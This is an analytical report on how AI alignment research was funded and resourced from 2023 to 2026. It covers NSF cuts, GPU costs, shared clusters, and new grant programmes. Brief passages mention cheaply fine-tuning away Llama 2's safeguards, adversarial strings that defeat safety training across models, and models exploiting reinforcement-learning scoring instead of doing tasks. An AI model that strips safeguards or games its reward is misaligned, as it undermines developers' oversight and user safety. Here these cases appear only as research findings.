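NSF began terminating grants across many subjects in April 2025. By 21 May it had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. Science education accounted for nearly half of the grants and about 65 percent of the money. Computer and information science accounted for only 85 of the 1,043 terminated grants in *NSF Summary* by Grant Witness, a project that tracks the cuts.

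AI safety was therefore not an obvious target, but researchers could lose a grant because of where they worked. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that nearly 200 of the terminated grants belonged to Harvard. At the end of July, the government suspended 280 NSF grants at UCLA, which had $90 million unspent. *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value* (Shan, 2025) counts 65 of them in computer and information science. UCLA told the affected researchers to stop spending the money immediately, according to the Daily Bruin (2025).

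Some of these interruptions were short. According to UCLA, a federal judge ordered NSF to restore the grants on 13 August, about two weeks after the suspension there. That September, a judge ruled that the government had cut Harvard's research funding unlawfully. Even a short suspension can do damage that a court order can't easily undo if a group stops hiring or a postdoctoral researcher takes another job.

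In the meantime, Harvard set aside $250 million of its own money for research, on top of the $500 million it normally spends each year. Its Faculty of Arts and Sciences offered to cover 80 percent of the operating costs of professors' terminated grants, as well as the stipends and tuition of graduate students who had depended on those grants. But Harvard FAS's *FAS Research Continuity Support* (2025) limited this help to one year and left the engineering school, where most of Harvard's computer scientists work, to issue its own guidance. Few independent researchers or small nonprofits could have drawn on similar reserves.

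In another dispute, NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley in April 2026 on the grounds that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that the researchers said they had received none. Two of the grants had already been terminated in 2025 and restored by a court. Newsday reports that only one of the suspensions mentioned money from China. Others concerned countries such as France, Germany and Japan.

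Four of the 11 first-round projects in NSF's safety programme involved Harvard, UCLA or Berkeley, all of which had grants interrupted. The Harvard project was probably the most exposed, because the government cut that university's grants so broadly. The published totals don't show which safety awards lost money, if any. An award's absence from the lists of cuts is weak evidence that it survived, because public grant records leave out suspensions and NSF had not updated its own list of terminations since June 2025.

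NSF has also funded some safety research outside its dedicated programme. AI Analytics' *Controlling Generative Models* describes an NSF award to Cornell for work on making generative models easier to control. But Ross wrote in May 2026 that new NSF grants had slowed to a trickle. In June 2026, Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* put the unspent money in terminated NSF grants at $762 million across all subjects. Alignment's share is unknown, but alignment groups looking for new money had to compete with many other researchers who had lost federal support.

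### An institute that closed for another reason

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, closed on 16 April 2024. Its researchers worked on AI safety, AI governance and risks to humanity's future. The institute blamed the closure on its relationship with the university's Faculty of Philosophy rather than on the funding shortages of the same period.

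According to the institute's closing statement, in 2020, two years before FTX failed, the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The statement gives the institute's side of the dispute, but nothing in it suggests that a funding cut caused the closure. Another donor could not have solved the problem, because the institute needed the faculty's permission to accept money and employ people.

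## What university groups could and could not do with the computing power they had

Besides money for students, university groups need computing power for many of their experiments. Most of these experiments run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once and can cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The number of GPUs needed varies greatly between kinds of alignment research, and some kinds need none.

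### From paper and pencil to a company's model

Theorists such as Vanessa Kosoy can do most of their work on a laptop. Simplex's experiments needed more computing power, but a single GPU can train a small transformer on artificial data.

Many other experiments use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and change them. With a few GPUs, a group can study the internal activity of a model with several billion weights, or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples). In one project listed by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, researchers spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2, after which it refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful instructions. This was evidence that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from a published model.

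Training a model from scratch takes far more computing power, and researchers have to do it to learn how an early stage of training affects the model's later behavior. Reinforcement learning on large models also takes a lot of computing power, because the model must generate many attempts at each task, which a program or another model then scores. Alignment researchers care about this stage because a model can learn to exploit the scoring instead of doing the task.

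Some questions about a model can't be answered with any number of GPUs if the company that built it hasn't released it. Anyone with an account can send prompts to such a model and study the replies. Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that defeat safety training, then showed that the strings also worked on GPT-4. But they could not examine GPT-4's internal activity or repeat its training with one step changed.

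Even specialist evaluators have trouble getting enough access to AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they often share one connection with a usage cap, and that some get only days to test a model before its release. Lawrence Chan, by then a former METR researcher, pointed out companies give this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A professor without such an arrangement can study only what the company has released.

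### Between one and eight GPUs

David Krueger's alignment group at Cambridge was short of computing power well before FTX failed. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger* describes a $200,000 grant for computing that the fund's grantmakers made in February 2021 through the Long-Term Future Fund. At the time, the group had fewer than two GPUs per member, and none of the best kind.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the common range was one to eight. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's computers at 3 out of 5 or lower, and one respondent reported waiting two or three days for a turn. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing. The survey recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and personal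 contacts, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) gives the same range of one to eight GPUs. That range may come from this survey, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. Princeton announced that it would buy 300 Nvidia H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000.

Published research shows a similar pattern. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 and found a median of four GPUs per paper. Only about a sixth of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. The study also compared 140 papers with their first authors' own accounts and found that 46 percent of these authors had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments they left out. The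 median also excludes projects that nobody attempted because they would have needed 64 GPUs.

Some universities have since bought large shared clusters. Stanford's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale* describes one with 248 H100s for more than 190 research groups, or about 1.3 each if all used it at once. Harvard professors can apply for up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, according to Harvard's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 accelerator awards request for proposals*. That allocation is enough for one ambitious experiment, but not for several years of a student's work.

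A few alignment groups had much more. In 2025, Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $2.6 million over three years for computing in Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. At October 2026 rental prices, that would keep about 36 H100s running continuously throughout that period. Open Philanthropy had earlier paid $1.4 million for a cluster that Steinhardt's laboratory shared with the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

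### What 25 training runs cost

Suppose a student has five sets of training examples meant to make a model more honest and wants to know which works best. Training is partly random, so the student trains the model on each set five times, using a different random seed each time, for 25 runs in all. The model has 6.9 billion parameters, and each run covers 100 million tokens, or word fragments.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short tests that four H100s would take 69 days to train a model of this size from scratch. The original training covered about 300 billion tokens, so each GPU would process about 45 million tokens an hour. One fine-tuning run would therefore take a little over two GPU-hours, or perhaps five with loading, testing and inefficiency.

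In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table compares the cost of 25 runs with $25,000, the median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in McAleese's overview.

| Experiment | GPU-hours per run | Cost of 25 runs | Cost as a multiple of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
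| Fine-tuning, 7 billion parameters | 5 | $340 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning, 70 billion | 50 | $3,400 | 0.14 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 billion | 384 | $26,300 | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, 70 billion | 3,840 | $263,000 | 10.5 |
| Training from scratch, 1 billion | 768 | $52,600 | 2.1 |
| Training from scratch, 7 billion | 6,624 | $454,000 | 18 |

The figures for reinforcement learning are based on an assumed eight GPUs for two days with the smaller model and ten times as much computing with the larger one. At the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, every cost would be 29 percent higher. Failed and exploratory runs could easily double the costs on top of that.

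A small grant could easily cover fine-tuning a small model, but reinforcement learning on the same model would use up the whole grant. Most such grants also had to cover a researcher's living expenses.

Memory also limits the size of the models a group can train. In ordinary training, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, for the weight itself and the numbers used to update it. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, which fits on two 80-gigabyte GPUs. A model with 70 billion needs about 1,120 gigabytes, or at least 14 such GPUs, which is more than the eight in a standard machine. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41 percent of respondents could not run a job across several machines.

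The student could fit the larger model on one machine by freezing its original weights and training a small number of added ones. But if the student wants to know how full training changes a model's behaviour, this method might give a different answer.

Buying hardware can be cheaper than renting it for a group that uses it constantly. In 2024 a machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, cost less than $200,000. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists a rental price of $1.38 an hour for each A100, so renting eight continuously for about two years would cost as much as buying the machine. This comparison excludes electricity and maintenance, which the university may pay for.

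### When people and data were scarcer

The best evidence that computing power was not the main constraint comes from a mid-2022 survey of AI researchers in the United States, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, and about two-thirds of those who completed it worked in universities.

Ninety percent of the survey's respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of computing. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or programmers, and about a fifth would first buy computing. They also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing.

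People who already used a lot of computing worried more than others about having enough in future, and the heaviest academic users worried most. Academics were also more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access.

Researchers who use little computing power may report little need for more because they have chosen work that suits their equipment. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. The survey therefore can't show what these researchers would have studied with more GPUs.

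The survey has other limits. Its mailing list had about 31,000 addresses, so if everyone on it was invited, fewer than 2 percent replied. It covered AI research in general, including robotics, and took place before ChatGPT came out. More alignment researchers now study language models, so more of them are heavy users of computing power.

Still, the result fits what MATS and Marius Hobbhahn said about alignment, where mentors and employers were scarce. More hardware would do little for a group with idle GPUs and nobody to supervise a new student, but it would greatly help a group that already has the people and wants to do reinforcement learning on a large model.

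Hao and colleagues found that papers from groups with more computing power tended to be cited more often, but such groups also tend to have better-known researchers, so computing power may not explain the difference. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers about language processing.

### Shared clusters

The Center for AI Safety runs a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, that safety researchers can use for free, according to its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. Renting that many GPUs continuously at Mills's price would cost about $3.1 million a year.

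Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) reports that by the end of 2024 the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them in that year. Not all of this was alignment research, as the list includes work on detecting malicious Android apps. Some of the papers might have appeared without the cluster, but it clearly gave many university groups computing they would otherwise have had to pay for.

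Independent researchers could never count on getting access to the cluster. Anyone could apply, but the center gave priority to professors because capacity was limited, and at one point it stopped taking applications. By September 2025, it accepted new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

Companies also give away computing time. Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026* describes an Nvidia programme that offers up to 30,000 hours on H100s, worth about $82,000 at October's price. The full amount would pay for the 25 reinforcement learning runs on the smaller model three times. But Nvidia offers it for robotics, self-driving vehicles, mobile networks and federated learning (training one model on data that stays in many places), so most alignment projects would not fit. Some newer alignment grants include computing credits.

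Public schemes are open to a wider range of work. In the United States, NSF's ACCESS programme approves small allocations quickly and awards larger ones after a competitive review. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol.

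Alignment groups have to compete with other fields for this computing time. Big research universities accounted for about 71 percent of users and three-quarters of computing time on the American national systems from 2014 to 2023, so the schemes have mostly helped groups that already had local clusters. The award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027, and in September 2026 NSF gave $35 million to set up a permanent operations centre for the AI resource.

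Public investment has grown much more slowly than private investment. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimates that companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. University groups could have more GPUs than before and still fall further behind the companies whose models they want to study.

### Open models and AI assistants since 2025

Better open-weight models have let university groups study more alignment questions. A group can now examine a capable model directly instead of studying a weaker one and hoping the results carry over. But the strongest open models are often too large for a typical university machine. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Ordinary training, at 16 bytes per parameter, would need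 more than 130 such GPUs.

A group can overcome the smaller of these obstacles by renting GPUs. Eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, can run the model for about $29 an hour at Mills's list price of $3.62 per GPU-hour. Renting works for an experiment that lasts a few days, but a year of continuous use would cost about $254,000.

The median advertised rental price of the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the oldest group became cheaper. The mix of listings changed over that time, so these trends are rough, but they suggest that research on small models has stayed affordable while groups that need the newest hardware pay much more. Even groups that could pay could not always rent new capacity. In spring 2026, customers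 had already booked all of it due before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

AI research assistants ease a shortage of staff rather than of computing power. Half of the respondents to Gelles and colleagues' survey wanted to spend extra money on people, and an AI assistant can do some of the programming that a group would otherwise hire someone to do. But a student who can set up an experiment in an afternoon will probably run more experiments, so the group will need more GPU time and will also have to pay for the assistant.

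These fees can be large for difficult work. OpenAI's runs on open mathematical problems cost up to $2,000 each, so one attempt a week could cost $104,000 a year, about as much as the doctoral student in the earlier example. Everyday coding help costs far less. Tests of AI agents are another growing expense, and some evaluators told Axios that larger tests were becoming prohibitively expensive.

The shortage of computing power has therefore eased for work on small and medium-sized models, and has partly become a problem of paying for usage. This is an inference, since the surveys of academic computing mostly describe work from before 2025. Universities were poorly prepared to pay this way. A group can often use a campus cluster without paying by the hour, but companies charge for every token, and most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no budget for renting computing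 power.

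## New programmes from governments, companies and science foundations

From late 2023, AI companies, science foundations and governments opened programmes that offered researchers cash, computing time or both. Much of this money came from outside the small group of philanthropists who had previously funded most alignment research, and most of it went to universities.

### Two company funds from 2023

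In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, supported by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The company's Superalignment team was studying how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. University laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for living costs.

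Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, published figures on the awards in 2024. About 2,700 people and groups had applied, and 50 received money, with a median award of $150,000. Graduate students won 25 of the awards, universities 22 and individuals two. About half of the money went to "weak-to-strong generalisation", a line of research the team had proposed. In a typical experiment, researchers train a large model on answers from a smaller one and check whether the large model outperforms the smaller one. The small model stands in for people who have to supervise a system cleverer than they are.

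Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team they had led. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants programme never held a second round, so students whose fellowships ended in 2025 could not reapply.

The AI Safety Fund lasted longer but did less for alignment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced it in October 2023 with over $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names a later group of grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Three of the projects are evaluations. SecureBio was to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, the University of Illinois was to test the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer, and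 Morgan State University planned to compare people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. A University of Toronto project on how sanctions regulate groups of language models is closer to alignment research.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that ran the fund at first, closed in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the management.

### Schmidt Sciences and the multi-agent fund

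In early 2025, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced 27 grants for basic research on AI safety. The grants totalled $10 million, or about $370,000 each, and went mainly to academics. Recipients could also apply to use the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster. Schmidt's 2026 call, on the science of trustworthy AI, was for larger projects, with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more.

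In June 2026 Schmidt Sciences joined Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, in a separate funding call worth up to $10 million, with support from Google's charitable arm. The call covers how large numbers of AI agents with different owners interact. If a thousand shops each used an agent to set prices, the agents might together settle on high prices or set off a crash even if each did exactly what its owner wanted, and making each model safe on its own would not prevent this.

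Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* sets out two tiers of grants, one of up to $300,000 and one of $300,000 to $1 million, both lasting one or two years. The fund could support about 33 projects at $300,000 each, or 10 at $1 million each. The organisers asked for realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents behave, stronger systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor and control large numbers of agents. Independent researchers could apply, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Applications closed in early August, and the organisers expected to announce awards in the autumn.

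Some companies give computing credits instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to people doing safety research on open-weight models. At October's GPU rental prices, $50,000 is almost twice the cost of the 25 reinforcement learning runs on a small model.

### The UK Alignment Project

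The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the largest of the new programmes devoted to alignment, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025, with over £15 million (about $20 million) from a coalition of governments, companies and foundations. The year before, Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Transformer's count is narrower than Open Philanthropy's own total for technical work, which included benchmarks.

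Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, usually for 6 to 24 months. Amazon's cloud business added up to £5 million in computing credits, according to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Applicants first wrote up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and 200 on the budget. Each shortlisted applicant then spent about a month improving the proposal with a UK AISI researcher, who did not sit on the panel that judged the final version.

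UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, less than 7.5 percent of all applications. The winners were in 8 countries, according to the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

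By the time UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, new partners had raised the total from £15 million to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the increase. At the same average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the late donations may have paid for as many as 27. The increase is good evidence that the programme had more good proposals than money, and OpenAI described its contribution as a way to fund more of the proposals that had already passed expert review. Open Philanthropy's technical team, by contrast, had been short of staff rather than money.

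Theorists had an unusually good chance of funding in this programme. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists topics roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and the institute told applicants that it had no preference between the two. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute's forum post about the call, explains that many of the questions concern debate and other ways to supervise capable systems because the institute's own teams and collaborators had worked on those topics.

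Eight of the 60 awards give some idea of the mix, and four of them look mainly mathematical:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study alignment. One of their subjects is what an AI system should remember and what its designers should make it forget.
- Ben Van Roy of Stanford will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.
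- The economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak are studying misalignment and trust between people and AI, as Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports.
- Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is developing statistical methods for failures too rare to turn up in ordinary tests, CIFAR reports. The Alignment Research Center works on the same problem.

Two more awards combine theory with experiments. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method, based on ideas from physics, whose results follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, engineers could predict what kind of solution training will find and perhaps steer training towards a safer one. Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto plans to generate artificial data from physics with a known structure, so that researchers can check whether a model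 has learned that structure.

John Duchi's project at Stanford, on the data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences, may or may not count as theory. LawZero, a nonprofit that the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Theory clearly received more than a token amount, but eight projects are too few to estimate its share of the whole round, and three of them are not a random sample because UK AISI chose them to show the programme's range.

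Nearly all of these people are professors with established careers in economics, statistics or physics. UK AISI's guidance invited researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". The programme brought new theorists into alignment but did much less for researchers who had been living on small grants when FTX failed.

In February 2026 both UK AISI and the government promised a second round for that summer, but it did not open as planned. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the project began, had by then left to lead Resolution with colleagues from the alignment team. Their departure may be part of the reason, since the programme relied on the institute's researchers to advise applicants.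 Some of the 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded in the first round had probably been counting on a second.

The institute's other grants are smaller and mostly less related to alignment. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, that offers universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI safety and security. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects, with up to £200,000 each, to protect infrastructure and social systems from AI failures.

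### Safeguarded AI and AI Forge

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public agency that funds high-risk research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it, and is among the most mathematically ambitious safety projects that any government has funded.

For example, if an AI system controls a power grid, engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of unacceptable outcomes, such as a blackout in a hospital. The AI system must supply a plan and a proof that, according to the model, the chance of such an outcome stays below a set limit. A separate program checks the proof, and if the check fails, the grid goes back to its ordinary controller. The people in charge need to understand the model and the specification, but not how the AI system works.

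A safety proof covers only what is in the model. If engineers left ice storms out of their model of a power grid, the AI system could prove that its plan was safe and still black out a hospital when one hit. Chatbots are much harder to cover than physical systems such as power grids, as is also the case in NSF's safety programme.

Much of the early money went to theorists. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in category theory, formal verification and "sociotechnical integration". Category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together, could let engineers join separate models of weather, electricity demand and power lines while keeping track of what they have proved about each.

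ARIA had also planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to train AI systems to use these mathematical tools, but it dropped the plan in late 2025. Commercial models were improving so fast that ARIA expected them to be able to use the tools anyway, and it shifted the programme from training safe AI systems to making the tools more powerful and more widely useful. ARIA still listed Safeguarded AI funding as open in October 2026.

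Researchers in agent foundations share ARIA's interest in guarantees, but most would struggle to fit their work into this programme. ARIA pays people to build tools for stated uses, whereas a theorist working on embedded agency may spend years looking for the right definition.

The United States chose a different design for its new programme, AI Forge. *DARPA And NSF Quietly Stood Up A Joint Forum* (Almeida, 2026) reports that the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced the programme on 1 June 2026 to fund university research on interpretability, control (strong evidence that a model will stay within set limits) and resistance to deliberate attacks. The agencies asked universities to say by 22 June what they could do, rather than propose projects. A new nonprofit would then choose teams from the responses as projects came up, and AI companies would supply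 computing power and access to models. The agencies announced no budget.

AI Forge could restore some public money to universities that lost federal grants in 2025 and 2026. Control is also closer to alignment than most of NSF's earlier safety programme was. But the agencies chose subjects that matter for national security, and mathematicians without a university post can't take part.

The programmes with published totals add up to about $155 million, slightly less than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. This total includes all £59 million of Safeguarded AI and converts pounds at the rate OpenAI used for its gift.

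### Who can use the money

Most of the programmes suit people who already have an employer.

| Programme | Size of award | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fast grants | $50,000 to $500,000 awarded | Universities, nonprofits, individuals and graduate students |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1m | Employees of universities, nonprofits and companies; independent researchers, usually through a host |
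| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and nonprofits |
| Multi-agent fund | Up to $1m | Independent and academic researchers, and institutions |
| AI Forge | No figures announced | Universities |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits | Anyone with a suitable safety project |

The Alignment Project's minimum grant is £50,000 (about $67,000), well above the $40,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund typically paid for six months. Applicants could ask for a longer period to reach the minimum, so it would not exclude many people on its own, and the grant's conditions are a bigger obstacle.

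UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that the lead applicant must be employed by the host organisation for the whole grant period. Doctoral students therefore can't usually lead a project, though a grant can pay for the months they work on one. Independent researchers were welcome to apply, and UK AISI would usually pair them with an organisation that could manage the money, though that organisation also had to agree. The document also warns that career changers with no evidence of relevant work were less likely to succeed.

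The grants are also paid monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on progress. An independent researcher who won £60,000 for six months would receive the first £10,000 after a month of work at the earliest, and would need two months' savings to start if the paperwork took another month. This delay matters little to a university, which pays its staff from its own accounts in the meantime. UK AISI could make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university, which could cause problems even for a professor.

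UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria, all of which an application had to meet. One was that the research should be "actionable", with clear and tangible outputs and some account of how others would use them. This is harder to promise honestly for researchers who are still looking for the right way to state a problem than for those testing a new training method, who can offer a paper, some code and a result by a certain date.

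Yet the rule did not exclude abstract work. Van Roy's project, a general model of how training goes wrong, won a grant even though it has no obvious test on a current AI system. Van Roy is a Stanford professor with a long record in reinforcement learning, so the panel had good grounds to expect a result. A less established theorist with the same idea would have had to convince the panel on the idea alone. This grant and the awards to well-known economists suggest that the programme was harder on people without a record or an institution than on theory.

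The programmes' design is defensible, because public bodies have to check whom they pay, and a fund with £27 million would have to make several hundred grants to spend it all on six-month stipends. But a new fund for teams did little to help a person who needed $40,000 to develop an early idea in 2025.

### Company money and independence

Several of these programmes depend partly on companies whose products the researchers may criticise. A company could affect the research by choosing the grantees or the questions, limiting what grantees publish, or stopping the payments.

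OpenAI had the most control over its own fast grants. It wrote the list of topics, chose the winners and spent about half of the money on research into an idea from its own team. This gave outside researchers a strong reason to study that idea over others, though they may well have thought it worth studying.

The AI Safety Fund's corporate funders initially left its administration to the Meridian Institute and set up an advisory committee that included outside experts as well as people from AI companies. After Meridian closed, the companies' own industry body ran the fund. Independence from funders matters more for evaluations than for most research, because the grantees may be testing models that their funders sell.

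OpenAI took a smaller role in the Alignment Project, giving $7.5 million (the £5.6 million in the total), which Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer. OpenAI wrote that its grant did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The timing supports this. OpenAI announced the grant five months after the call for proposals closed, when expert reviewers had already assessed the proposals, so it could not have shaped that round's questions either.

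The programme's general rules are looser than OpenAI's promise. The application guidance lets each funder review and score proposals by its own criteria. At least one funder, Canada's AI Safety Institute, reserved its money, up to $1 million, for Canadian research. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that four Canadian researchers won awards. People are unlikely to object to a government supporting its own scientists, but a company could use the same rule to favour work that suits its products.

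The advisers also have some influence over the questions, as UK AISI says they guide the programme's direction and research focus. Most are academics, and two, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise its support for provable guarantees. A minority have company ties, including Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Sydney Levine, who works at Google DeepMind. The emphasis on proofs also suggests that companies aren't setting the agenda.

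The safeguards for publication are weaker. UK AISI told applicants that it would decide any restrictions on publishing case by case, depending on the source of the money. For-profit applicants may receive equity investment instead of a grant, and their investors may want to keep some results private. A researcher who expects to find a flaw in a funder's model would do well to get a written agreement protecting the right to publish before starting.

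Schmidt Sciences manages the multi-agent fund's call, which keeps Google at some distance. But the organisers name a Google DeepMind paper as one of three that inspired the topics, so Google has influenced the research questions at least indirectly. AI Forge will rely on companies for computing power and models, and the agencies' announcement did not explain the terms. A university team could lose its access halfway through a project if a company disliked the direction of its work.

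OpenAI says companies have reason to support research they don't control, because if today's main methods stop working on more capable systems, the world will need ideas that did not come from the same few laboratories. This is a good argument for funding theory in particular and for letting someone else choose the projects, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving again. The company's gift made up about a fifth of the £27 million, enough for roughly 12 projects of average size.

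## New sources of money for individuals and small projects

By autumn 2026, someone who needed $40,000 to test a research idea could no longer apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Several newer funds made grants of about that size, but they chose projects in different ways.

Manifund, a funding website that Austin Chen founded in 2023, makes every proposal public. Donors can give to any project, and regrantors can spend their budgets without a committee's approval, so a project can get money within days. In 2025 about $6 million went through the site in 234 grants, an average of $25,600, which is close to the LTFF's median grant.

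Manifund's drawback is that nobody has to read an application. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises Manifund's team and some of its regrantors, but complains that many of the best regrantors seem inactive and that others were poor choices. Manifund also didn't make it clear to applicants that their proposals might never be evaluated by anyone with a budget. Timaeus got its first money from Manifund's regrantors, while Vanessa Kosoy's appeal there raised nothing. Kosoy's appeal may have failed because nobody with money looked at it, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the research.

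JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. It pools money from several donors and had raised about $30 million by mid-2026. The fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, so adding its total to Manifund's would count some money twice.

The Transformative AI Fund is the official successor to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), but the AI Risk Mitigation Fund is closer to the old LTFF. Caleb Parikh runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and some of the LTFF's former managers planned to keep making grants there part-time. The Transformative AI Fund has a new leader, Lowe Lundin. It takes applications at any time and makes small grants to individuals and early-stage projects. It started with about $900,000, enough for 22 six-month stipends of $40,000.

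BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. By summer it had awarded about $400,000 and planned to increase that tenfold.

### How the S-process splits the bill

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allocates money through the S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators estimate how much good the next dollar would do at each project. The estimate usually falls as a project gets more money, so an evaluator might value a theorist's first $50,000 above everything else in the round and the next $50,000 much less. Software then lets the evaluators take turns putting money where they think it would do the most good. Funders decide which evaluators to trust and how much money each one can allocate.

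In July 2026 Oliver Habryka opened a version of this method to other donors through a new platform. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their total giving in the round (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*).

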